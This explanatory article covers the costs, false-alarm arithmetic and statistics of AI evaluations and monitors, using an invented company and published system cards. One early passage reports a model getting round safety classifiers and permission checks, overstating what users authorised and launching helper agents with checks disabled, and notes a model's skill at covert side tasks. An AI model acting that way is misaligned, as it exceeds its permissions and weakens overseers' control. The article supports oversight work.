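# Running many evaluations and monitors in AI oversight: costs, false alarms and gaming

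## What AI evaluations and monitors measure, and why their number grows

AI oversight means finding out what an AI system can do, watching what it does in use, and stepping in when something goes wrong. It relies on evaluations and monitors. An evaluation is a test, usually given before release, that measures a model's ability to do something, such as write working malware, or its tendency to do it, such as when a stranger asks. A monitor is a program, model or person that checks what an AI system does while it is in use. "Measurement" covers both. Developers have added many measurements since 2025. Each one takes money and attention, so the people in charge of oversight have to decide how many are enough.

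### An evaluation, a monitor and a dashboard

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes a "system card" with each major model, a document describing the tests it ran before release. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contains a typical evaluation. Testers sent each model tens of thousands of requests, in several languages, that plainly broke the company's usage rules. One asked how to develop ransomware that can spread through a corporate network. An automatic grader judged whether each reply was harmful. Opus 4 replied harmlessly 98.43% of the time, give or take 0.30 percentage points. A model that refused everything would score 100% on this test, so the testers also ran a companion set of innocent requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition at home. Opus 4 refused 0.07% of those.

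Monitors matter most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model under two sets of safeguards) reports that this monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous uses) and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

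A dashboard gathers the results of many separate measurements in one place. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, runs a public one called Evaluation Cards. Visitors can look up a model and a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them) to see the reported score, who reported it, and which details of the set-up they left out. At least one such detail is missing for 78% of the results, so nobody else can properly repeat those tests. Some developers keep their own dashboards. According to a 2025 comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub is a web page with current test results for nine of the company's models.

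### Why nearly all of them are proxies

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters. An overseer wants to know how often real people, some of them patient and devious, will get harmful help from Opus 4, but the test above measures how often a program flags single replies to blunt requests. Anthropic noticed that most of the remaining harmful replies were to requests with subtle bad intent, so the score would probably fall on a test set with more of those requests.

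The monitoring figure is also a proxy. "Fewer than 0.01%" is the rate at which the monitoring caught such behaviour, and the true rate also includes whatever it missed. Anthropic found no overt malice or long-term deception in Mythos 5.1 this way. But according to the same card, the model is among the most capable the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

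Sometimes a proxy differs too much from its target for the result to be conclusive. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training could run an influence campaign. The model's score fell in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But the model only had to influence simulated people, and the test appeared to be so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models, so Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive.

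Proxies can also make a model look worse than it is. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) quotes Anthropic on an airline booking benchmark where the listed right answer was to refuse to change a basic economy ticket. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights, which the airline's rules allowed.

GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam is probably the best-known case of a test measuring something other than the ability people care about. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) use it in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* to point out that practising law is different from passing the exam. A few measurements do directly capture what the overseer cares about, such as a log that records whether an agent deleted a customer database, but few harms are that easy to specify in advance.

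### Five numbers and a small table

An invented company shows how overseers describe a monitor in numbers. Its agents make 1,000,000 runs a week, where a run is one task that an agent carries out from start to finish, together with the record of its actions. Of these runs, 20 are incidents: they contain the harmful or unauthorised action that the company wants to find. One monitor reads every run and gives it a suspicion score. The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alert. In an average week the results look like this:

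| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless run | 5,000 | 994,980 | 999,980 |
| Total | 5,016 | 994,984 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate is the share of incidents that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, 5,000 of 999,980, or 0.5%. The base rate is the share of all runs that are incidents, 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be incidents, 16 of 5,016, or about 0.32%, so a reviewer at this company opens about 300 alerts for each real incident.

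People often confuse a monitor's false alarm rate, the share of harmless runs it flags, with its precision, the share of its alerts that are real incidents. If a monitor flags only one harmless run in 200, nearly all of its alerts are still false, because harmless runs outnumber incidents by about 50,000 to one. On a test set in which a tenth of the runs are incidents, the same monitor's precision is about 95%.

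Lowering the monitor's threshold makes it flag more incidents but also more harmless runs, and raising it reduces both. A detection rate is therefore not very informative without the false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags every run has a detection rate of 100%.

A base rate of 0.002% is at least compatible with Anthropic's figure of fewer than one case in 10,000 completions, although a run can contain many completions and most of what Anthropic caught was mild. A real company could not fill in the whole table. It would see the 5,016 alerts and, after review, the 16 incidents among them, but it would miss the other four because nobody reads the almost one million remaining runs.

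### How fast the number grows

The length of Anthropic's system cards gives a first, rough idea of how evaluations have grown. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, put the Claude Opus 4 card at 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figures for the next three models also come from bloggers: dave.engineer for Opus 4.5, ypyl (2026), in *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, for Opus 4.6, and kingjinsight for Opus 4.7. The last three rows of the table give minimum page counts, taken from the tables of contents in Anthropic's own documents.

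| System card | Published | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | about 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | reportedly 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | at least 316 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | at least 193 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | at least 210 |

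The cards more than doubled in length within thirteen months and then shrank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 may partly explain the decrease. The card states that, for some models that do not push the frontier of capability, the company may leave out laborious studies such as uplift trials (experiments on how much a model helps people with a dangerous task), because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This cannot explain the length of the September card, which covers a more capable model than the June one.

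Page counts are not a very good proxy. By kingjinsight's breakdown, about 40 pages of the Opus 4.7 card cover model welfare, which has little to do with whether the model is safe to release. Anthropic's cards are also unusually long, which may reflect thoroughness or wordiness. The Future of Life Institute counted 17 pages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 31 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3. *GPT 5.5*, which thezvi wrote after reading two of Anthropic's cards, calls OpenAI's later card stingy.

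*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the coalition's dashboard and reports a collection of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The live site now lists 134,652 scores. The two totals are not directly comparable because the site counts unique combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, while the paper counts reported results.

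The number of different things that people measure is much smaller. Reuel and colleagues sort benchmarks into families that measure the same thing or have a common origin, and the site shows 93 families. The aiXamine family contains 311 benchmarks, while the AgentHarm family contains one. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports 2,200 benchmarks in a related database, many of them variations on popular ones. When a model is said to have passed several hundred tests, it is therefore useful to know how many families they came from.

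### Why developers keep adding them

New abilities bring new risks, and each risk needs a check. The Opus 4 card was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, which covers deception, hidden goals and attempts at self-preservation. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described new monitors introduced with the model. These classifiers trigger on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work towards competing frontier models. The same card also spends about 36 pages checking whether its own alignment results are reliable, including whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The closest counterpart in the Opus 4 card is two pages long.

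Old benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the top score, so developers introduce harder ones. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 added more difficult tests of the model's safeguards. Introducing new benchmarks does not always raise the total, because developers also drop some. In June 2026, Anthropic reported its own results on four cybersecurity capability benchmarks. In July it dropped one and added two, for a total of five. By September it had dropped one of the two new benchmarks and was again reporting four.

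Developers' own safety frameworks add more evaluations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, required extensive testing of Opus 4 before release in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, some with safety training and some without, and generally repeated every evaluation on each. Where possible, it also ran each evaluation with and without the model's extended reasoning mode, so adding one test can produce a dozen new results.

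Abdu and Jacobs attribute the growth to commercial incentives. The companies that build and sell AI also play a leading part in designing and promoting its evaluations, and they can use good scores as advertising. New benchmarks appear constantly, with little agreement on which of them suits which purpose. Abdu and Jacobs conclude that companies can choose strategically among them, which weakens evaluations. Their essay argues from incentives and does not measure how often this happens. On the Evaluation Cards site, 92% of the scores come from third parties and 8% from developers, so developers do not produce most of the scores in circulation. This only partly answers Abdu and Jacobs, because developers can still choose which results to announce.

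The remaining pressure to run more evaluations comes from laws and public promises. Anthropic brings in external evaluators under its compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators will presumably want to run some tests of their own.

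### The decision in front of the company

Companies can add a measurement to meet a legal duty or support a marketing plan, whether or not anyone learns something from it. Neither reason applies to the invented company, which runs one monitor and is considering adding four more. Each of the five would detect 80% of incidents and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless runs. The managers want to catch the four incidents a week that the company now misses. Four more monitors might catch nearly all of them, or they might miss the same four runs for the same reasons and add only false alarms. The managers can't tell which will happen from the two rates alone, and the people who read the alerts are already busy. They therefore need to know when one more measurement improves oversight.

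## Working out what each evaluation and monitor costs

The managers can't yet say what four more monitors would add, but they can work out what the monitors would cost. The cost of a measurement includes building it, computing time, repeated runs, grading, human review, delay to a release, and expert time taken from other work. Building is mostly a one-off cost, while computing time and grading recur with every model version the company tests. A monitor costs something on every run, and each alert takes up a reviewer's time.

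### Building the test

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that getting even one existing agent benchmark to run could take a person-week. The shared software they wrote to compare AI agents on nine public benchmarks cut the set-up time to hours. Writing that software was a large project, so it probably only makes sense for someone with many tests to run.

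New tests can cost much more, especially if they need materials that are hard to get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, describes a client asking EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about them at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone tested a model. One AI company was unconcerned and told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet.

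Building costs can also recur, because developers have to replace tests that become too easy for models and sometimes find faults late. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for runs on an airline benchmark when they discovered that its agent software contained actual test questions, and they had to discard the results.

### Computing time

Model providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. At each step of a task, an agent's software typically sends the model the whole record so far. This is why about 97% of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, are input. Because the record grows with each step, an agent that takes twice as many steps uses roughly four times as many input tokens, although discounts for repeated text can reduce the added cost.

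In *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), the EvalEval Coalition added up the costs of testing. The main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000. The average was $1.84 per run, but testing one agent on one whole benchmark cost from $0.12 to $2,829.

These prices are for older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Kapoor and colleagues used the rates of 24 September 2025. They skipped Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they expected running it there to cost about $20,000. The leaderboard's data have since grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), but many combinations are still missing because the runs are expensive.

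The costs of newer evaluations vary just as widely. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Testing nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, took 3,069 runs and cost $125,606, or about $41 per run. Failed runs accounted for 62% of that total. *CFAgentBench* puts the cost of running its forty tasks five times each at $35 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $57 for Claude Opus 4.8, or less than 30 cents per run. Cost seems to depend more on the length of the tasks than on the age of the model.

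Set-ups with similar scores can also have very different prices. The table shows one pair from the older leaderboard and two newer pairs from *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests scientific agents on questions about the Earth and natural hazards, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which has 555 tasks in business software.

| Benchmark | More expensive set-up | Cheaper set-up | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
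| Online Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use: 40%, $1,577 | GPT-5 with SeeAct: 42%, $171 | 9 |
| *EarthVerse* | GPT-5.6 Sol: 81.7 points, $2,502 | GPT-5.6 Terra: 80.1 points, $1,109 | 2.3 |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Claude Opus 5: 82.7%, $191 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 83.6%, $16 | 12 |

Browser-Use and SeeAct are scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The Online Mind2Web pair differs in both model and scaffold, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone.

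An overseer can't take advantage of these gaps by testing a cheaper model than the one the company uses. Changing the scaffold is risky because the results may not hold for the set-up customers get. But the overseer chooses the monitor model, and a cheap one may do nearly as well as an expensive one. The benchmarks in the table are only weak evidence for this, because they measure how well agents do tasks rather than how well they spot incidents.

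### Repeated runs

The $40,000 covered one attempt at each task by each set-up. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates, by simple multiplication, that running each cell (one model on one benchmark) eight times would cost about $320,000. The case for repeating runs is fairly strong. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight attempts.

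Repeats matter in safety tests for the same reason. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one in eight attempts at a task. A single attempt will miss this 87.5% of the time, while eight attempts will miss it about 34% of the time. An overseer who doesn't have the budget for eight attempts at everything could repeat only the tasks where a failure would be serious.

Testing several versions of a model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, multiplies the cost again. The coalition's most extreme example is Pythia, a research project that released 154 saved versions of each of 16 small models. Running a standard set of tests on every version could cost more than the original training.

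### Grading

PaperBench, on which agents try to reproduce twenty machine learning papers, shows how expensive grading can be. According to the coalition's article, running OpenAI's o1 model on it costs about $8,000. A grader then has to check the work against 8,316 criteria. Grading with o3-mini, a small model, adds $1,320, while grading with o1 would add about $16,600, about twice the cost of the runs.

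Grading is much cheaper when there is a short answer to check. *FutureSim* (2026) tests forecasting agents on past world events. Each run needs over 10,000 answer checks, which cost less than $50 in total. That is still a noticeable addition to the run itself, which costs $50 with one model and $150 with another. Published prices often leave out grading. The *CRM-Agent-Bench* figures, for instance, exclude both the grader and the model that plays the customer.

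### Human review

The amount of human review that an agent needs is hard to guess from its score. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Each agent also stated how confident it was in its answer. The idea is that a hospital accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability and cost of this arrangement are then:

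reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

cost per case = cost of the agent's run + (share reviewed × cost of one review)

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. By the formula above, about 84% of its accepted answers were correct, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

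No clinicians took part in the experiment. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases correctly, so the exact shares are only rough. With the same thresholds, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right about 81% of the time. Both agents also overshot the target, at 86% and 83% reliability, so each could have met it with less review. Even so, two agents with the same score can need very different amounts of human work. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an extreme case. It used only five different confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a human.

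The assumption about reviewers also limits how accurate the whole arrangement can be. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and accepted answers are right less often, no threshold can raise overall accuracy above 90%. In practice, reviewers may also become less accurate as the number of cases grows.

### Delay and expert time

The cost of delaying a release depends on what the company would have earned in the meantime, so it's hard to put a general price on it. Developers seem to have protected their release dates partly by giving testers less time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and reach its request limit before they can finish a thorough evaluation. Axios doesn't report how many testers said this, so it's unclear how common it is.

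More money wouldn't necessarily help these testers. Kapoor and colleagues cut their testing time from weeks to hours by running hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, but testers with capped access to a model can't do that. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, thinks the underlying problem is that developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests just before release come too late, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal testing. Testing earlier would relieve some of the time pressure before release, but it would also mean paying to test more versions.

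Expert time can be a large hidden cost. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, compares agents with human experts, who made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours in total. Wages are only part of the cost, since the experts could have spent that time on other work. If the only person who understands a company's monitors spends a week setting up a benchmark, nobody improves the monitors that week.

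### Making tests cheaper

The largest savings in computing so far are on static benchmarks, where a model answers a fixed list of questions. Researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of such tests from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. Another group reduced a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. This works because a small share of the questions accounts for most of the differences between models.

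Agent benchmarks can be shrunk by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. This figure is based on a method from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which keeps only the tasks with a pass rate of 30% to 70% among earlier agents. If a share *p* of agents pass a task, the information it gives about which agents are better is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). A task that 98% of agents pass therefore gives less than a tenth as much information as one that half of them pass, which gives the most. Dropping the easy and hard tasks removed 44% to 70% of all tasks. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, so the range of 2 to 3.5 is slightly generous. The agent rankings stayed close to the original ones, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.95.

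Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten for several reasons. They are already small, and one with 50 tasks can't be cut a hundredfold. Success on one task also only weakly predicts success on another. In the eight benchmarks Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. Results depend on the scaffold as well as the model, so a subset of tasks that works for one scaffold may not work for another. Each remaining task also still requires a long run, and its result depends partly on chance.

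Stopping runs early reduces the cost of the tasks that remain. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains two small classifiers on past runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure, using signs such as repeated actions, error messages and test results. If either classifier's confidence is high enough after a step, the run ends and the prediction becomes the score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, this stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of steps. The predictions were right 95% of the time, and agents' overall scores changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. Across three benchmarks, the method saved 13% to 26% of steps.

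That would be a useful saving on SWE-bench Verified, where one pass cost $715 to $935 with three leading models in June 2026. But the method needs past runs on the same benchmark, so it can't help with a new one. It might also work poorly with Ndzomga's filter, because the tasks that half of all agents pass are presumably the hardest to predict.

Sharing results can also save money. Developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for overlapping tests, and the coalition argues that reusing even half of the expensive results would save more than all the compression methods combined. A company can cut monitoring costs with a cascade, in which an expensive monitor checks only what a cheap one flags.

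### Whether a shortened test still finds rare failures

Rankings help someone choose between agents, but an overseer usually wants to know how often one particular agent does something harmful. A shortened test is much worse for estimating that. In Ndzomga's experiments, predictions of the full score were far less stable than the rankings, and he advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability.

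His filter would also remove many of the tasks that matter most for safety. If 49 out of 50 agents behave well on a task and one deletes a customer's files, the pass rate is 98% and the filter drops the task. Dropping it makes sense for ranking agents, since the task separates very few of them, but not for finding the agent that deletes files.

Even a random selection is more likely to miss a rare failure, because fewer runs give the failure fewer chances to appear. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of showing up in 3,000 runs. That chance falls to about 60% if the test is 3.3 times shorter, and to 3% if it is 100 times shorter.

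Early stopping causes a different problem, because its classifiers predict whether the agent will complete the task, and an agent can do damage while completing it. Shi and colleagues describe a 45-step run in which the agent made the correct repair at step 23. Stopping there gives the right score at about half the price, but doesn't show what the agent would have done in the remaining 22 steps.

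In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs and locate the original error in each. The typical error came 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. These were ordinary failures rather than harmful actions, and the locations are one model's judgement. Still, they suggest that a run stopped in the middle may contain the cause of a problem without its consequences.

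Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for comparing versions during development and full runs for final scores. An overseer could likewise use the short test to check whether a change has made the agent better or worse, and keep the full test, with complete runs, for decisions about release.

### The company's prices

The invented company pays $0.02 per run for each monitor and $10 for each human review, which takes ten minutes. Both prices are assumptions, but the monitor price is plausible. The records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or 115,000 per run. At September 2025 prices, processing 115,000 tokens would have cost about one cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, and $1.73 with Claude Opus 4.1, so the company's monitors have to use cheap models. The review price amounts to $60 an hour, which may be too low if the reviewers are security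 specialists.

The company can use these prices to compare the cost of looking for incidents before release and in use. Incidents make up 0.002% of its runs, so it would need about 150,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of at least one incident. Doing these runs as an evaluation would cost about $276,000, at the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run. In use, the company makes the runs anyway, so it would pay only $3,000 to monitor them and about $7,500 to review the 750 false alarms, although the monitor would miss one incident in five. Designing evaluation tasks to provoke the failure can narrow this difference in cost, and evaluations find the failure before customers are exposed to it.

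Having a person review one run costs as much as having a monitor read 500 runs. The monitor wrongly flags one in 200 harmless runs, so the company spends on average 2 cents per run on the monitor and 5 cents on reviewing its false alarms. The weekly bill for five monitors therefore depends mainly on how many false alarms they raise in total.

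## Estimating how many false alarms a set of tests will raise

Before paying for any monitors, the company can estimate how many false alarms a set of them will raise. It needs the number of harmless runs, each monitor's false alarm rate, and an assumption about how often the monitors flag the same runs. A similar calculation works for evaluations, where a false alarm is a result that looks like a safety problem but is due to chance.

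### From the base rate to precision

Three rates determine a monitor's precision:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

For the company's monitor, this is about 0.0016% / (0.0016% + 0.5%), which gives the same 0.32% as the table of weekly results.

With over 300 false alerts for each true one, a better detection rate barely improves precision. Catching all 20 incidents would raise precision to only 0.40%, while halving the false alarm rate instead would raise it to 0.64%. For half of its alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only 16 harmless runs a week, or one in 62,500.

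Computer security researchers ran into this problem decades ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten entries each, so the base rate is 0.002%, the same as the company's. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarm. He assumed this base rate rather than measuring it, but the conclusion holds for any similarly rare event.

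The false alarm rate also needs a clear definition. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that security papers use the term for several different quantities, including the share of harmless events that a detector flags, the share of alerts that are false, and the share of attacks that the detector misses. For the company's monitor these would be 0.5%, 99.7% and 20%. An overseer who compares two products by their advertised false alarm rates should check that both vendors measured the same quantity.

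### The weekly bill for five monitors

The simplest way to use five monitors is the any-alert rule: a reviewer reads every run that at least one monitor flags. If *n* monitors make independent errors and each flags a share *f* of harmless runs, the combined false alarm rate is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Here (1 − *f*)^*n* is the chance that none of the *n* monitors flags a harmless run. For the company, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^5, or about 2.5%, which produces about 24,750 false alerts a week. The chance that all five miss an incident is 0.2^5, or 0.03%, so together they catch practically all 20 incidents, four more than one monitor does.

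At the prices above ($0.02 per run for each monitor and $10 per review), one monitor costs about $70,000 a week, or roughly $4,400 per incident caught. Five monitors cost about $348,000. The four additional incidents therefore cost about $69,500 each. That average hides a steep rise, because each new monitor has fewer incidents left to find:

| Monitor added | Extra false alerts | Extra incidents caught | Extra weekly cost | Cost per extra incident |
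|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | 16 | $70,160 | $4,400 |
| Second | 4,975 | 3.2 | $69,780 | $21,800 |
| Third | 4,950 | 0.64 | $69,510 | $108,600 |
| Fourth | 4,925 | 0.13 | $69,250 | $541,000 |
| Fifth | 4,901 | 0.03 | $69,010 | $2.7 million |

If an undetected incident costs the company $50,000 on average, it should buy the second monitor but no more. If an incident could destroy the company, even the fourth might be worth buying. The managers need at least a rough estimate of an incident's cost to decide how many monitors to buy.

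These estimates assume that the monitors' errors are independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, without that assumption, *n* monitors that each have a false alarm rate of *f* have a combined rate of at least *f* and at most *n* × *f*. Five monitors will therefore raise between 5,000 and 25,000 false alerts a week. Assuming independence gives close to the highest possible number of false alarms, but it is optimistic about detection, because monitors that share blind spots would catch fewer than four additional incidents.

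Gao derived these limits for a single monitor that gets several chances to raise an alarm about the same task. If its errors at each step are independent, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per step will wrongly flag 40% of harmless ten-step tasks and 64% of twenty-step ones. The company's monitor gives each run one score, so its 0.5% false alarm rate already applies to the whole run. If it instead wrongly flagged 0.5% of individual steps, and each run had twenty steps, it would raise about 95,000 false alerts a week.

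### Forty tests before release

The company also runs forty evaluations on each new version of its agent and compares the results with those of the previous version. Each evaluation raises an alert if the new version does worse by more than chance would easily explain, with a false alarm rate of 5%. If nothing has changed, two evaluations will still raise an alert on average. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

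According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), technical reports on AI models usually present scores for several models at once, but the standard tools for handling uncertainty in those scores only cover comparisons between two models.

The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests, so each of the forty gets a false alarm rate of 5%/40, or 0.125%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests make independent errors. The Šidák correction instead solves the any-alert formula for *f*, which gives 0.128% for forty tests, so the choice between the two hardly matters here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction for confidence intervals on small samples.

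Both corrections make real problems harder to detect. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result. A test with a 5% false alarm rate flags any decline of more than 1.64 standard errors, while Bonferroni raises the limit to 3.02. Suppose the agent has become worse by three standard errors. The measured decline will vary around that value, so it will exceed the first limit 91% of the time but the second only 49% of the time. With Bonferroni, the company would need about 2.1 times as much test data to detect the decline 91% of the time.

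Repeating only the tests that raise an alert often works better. If the company repeats those tests on fresh questions and acts only when the second result is also bad, each test's false alarm rate falls to 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm among the forty is then about 10%, and the chance of detecting the same real decline is 83%. If nothing has changed, the company repeats only two tests on average.

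A milder correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the alerts. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if nothing had changed. The company sorts its forty p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/40, the second with 5% × 2/40, and so on. It finds the last p-value within its limit, then treats that result and all those before it as real.

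Benjamini–Hochberg's advantage over Bonferroni is largest when many of the results reflect real changes. Suppose ten of the forty results reflect real declines of three standard errors. By a rough calculation, the company would detect about five of them with Bonferroni and seven or eight with Benjamini–Hochberg. With no correction, it would detect about nine but also get one or two false alarms.

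In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a study of how to make models less inclined to flatter users, 77 of the 166 statistical tests survive the procedure at 5%. About four of those 77 could be false on average, but the procedure can't identify which ones. *ProactBench* (2026) shows how much the choice of correction can matter. It correlates each of its three scores with six existing benchmarks across 16 models. For one score, three of the six correlations survived Benjamini–Hochberg, but none survived Holm–Bonferroni, a refined version of Bonferroni.

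For release tests, the milder correction is usually better if someone will investigate each alert anyway, because an unnecessary investigation takes a few hours, while a real problem missed under the stricter Bonferroni correction reaches customers. Bonferroni is better when a single alert triggers something expensive, such as cancelling the release.

### Setting a threshold and checking it

The same division can make five monitors cheaper. The company could raise each monitor's threshold until it flags only 0.1% of harmless runs, so that the five together raise about 5,000 false alerts a week again. If the suspicion scores of harmless runs and incidents follow bell curves of the same width, each monitor's detection rate would fall from 80% to about 63%. Five independent monitors would still catch 19.9 of the 20 incidents, and the weekly cost would fall from $348,000 to about $150,000. Each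 additional incident caught would then cost about $20,700. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes, so the company would have to check the detection rate on its own runs.

To do that, it needs a way to choose a threshold from data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simple one called conformal risk control. A separate model scores each step of an AI system's output for safety, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as one score is bad enough. To set the threshold, the overseer collects *n* harmless outputs from the same kind of use and counts how many of them each possible threshold would flag. If a threshold flags *k* of them, it qualifies when

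(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit on the false alarm rate

The overseer then picks the most sensitive threshold that qualifies. Adding one to both numbers amounts to assuming that the monitor will wrongly flag the next harmless output, which guards against a lucky sample. With 1,000 harmless runs and a limit of 0.5%, the company could accept a threshold that flags four of them. With fewer than 199 runs, no threshold would qualify, not even one that flags nothing.

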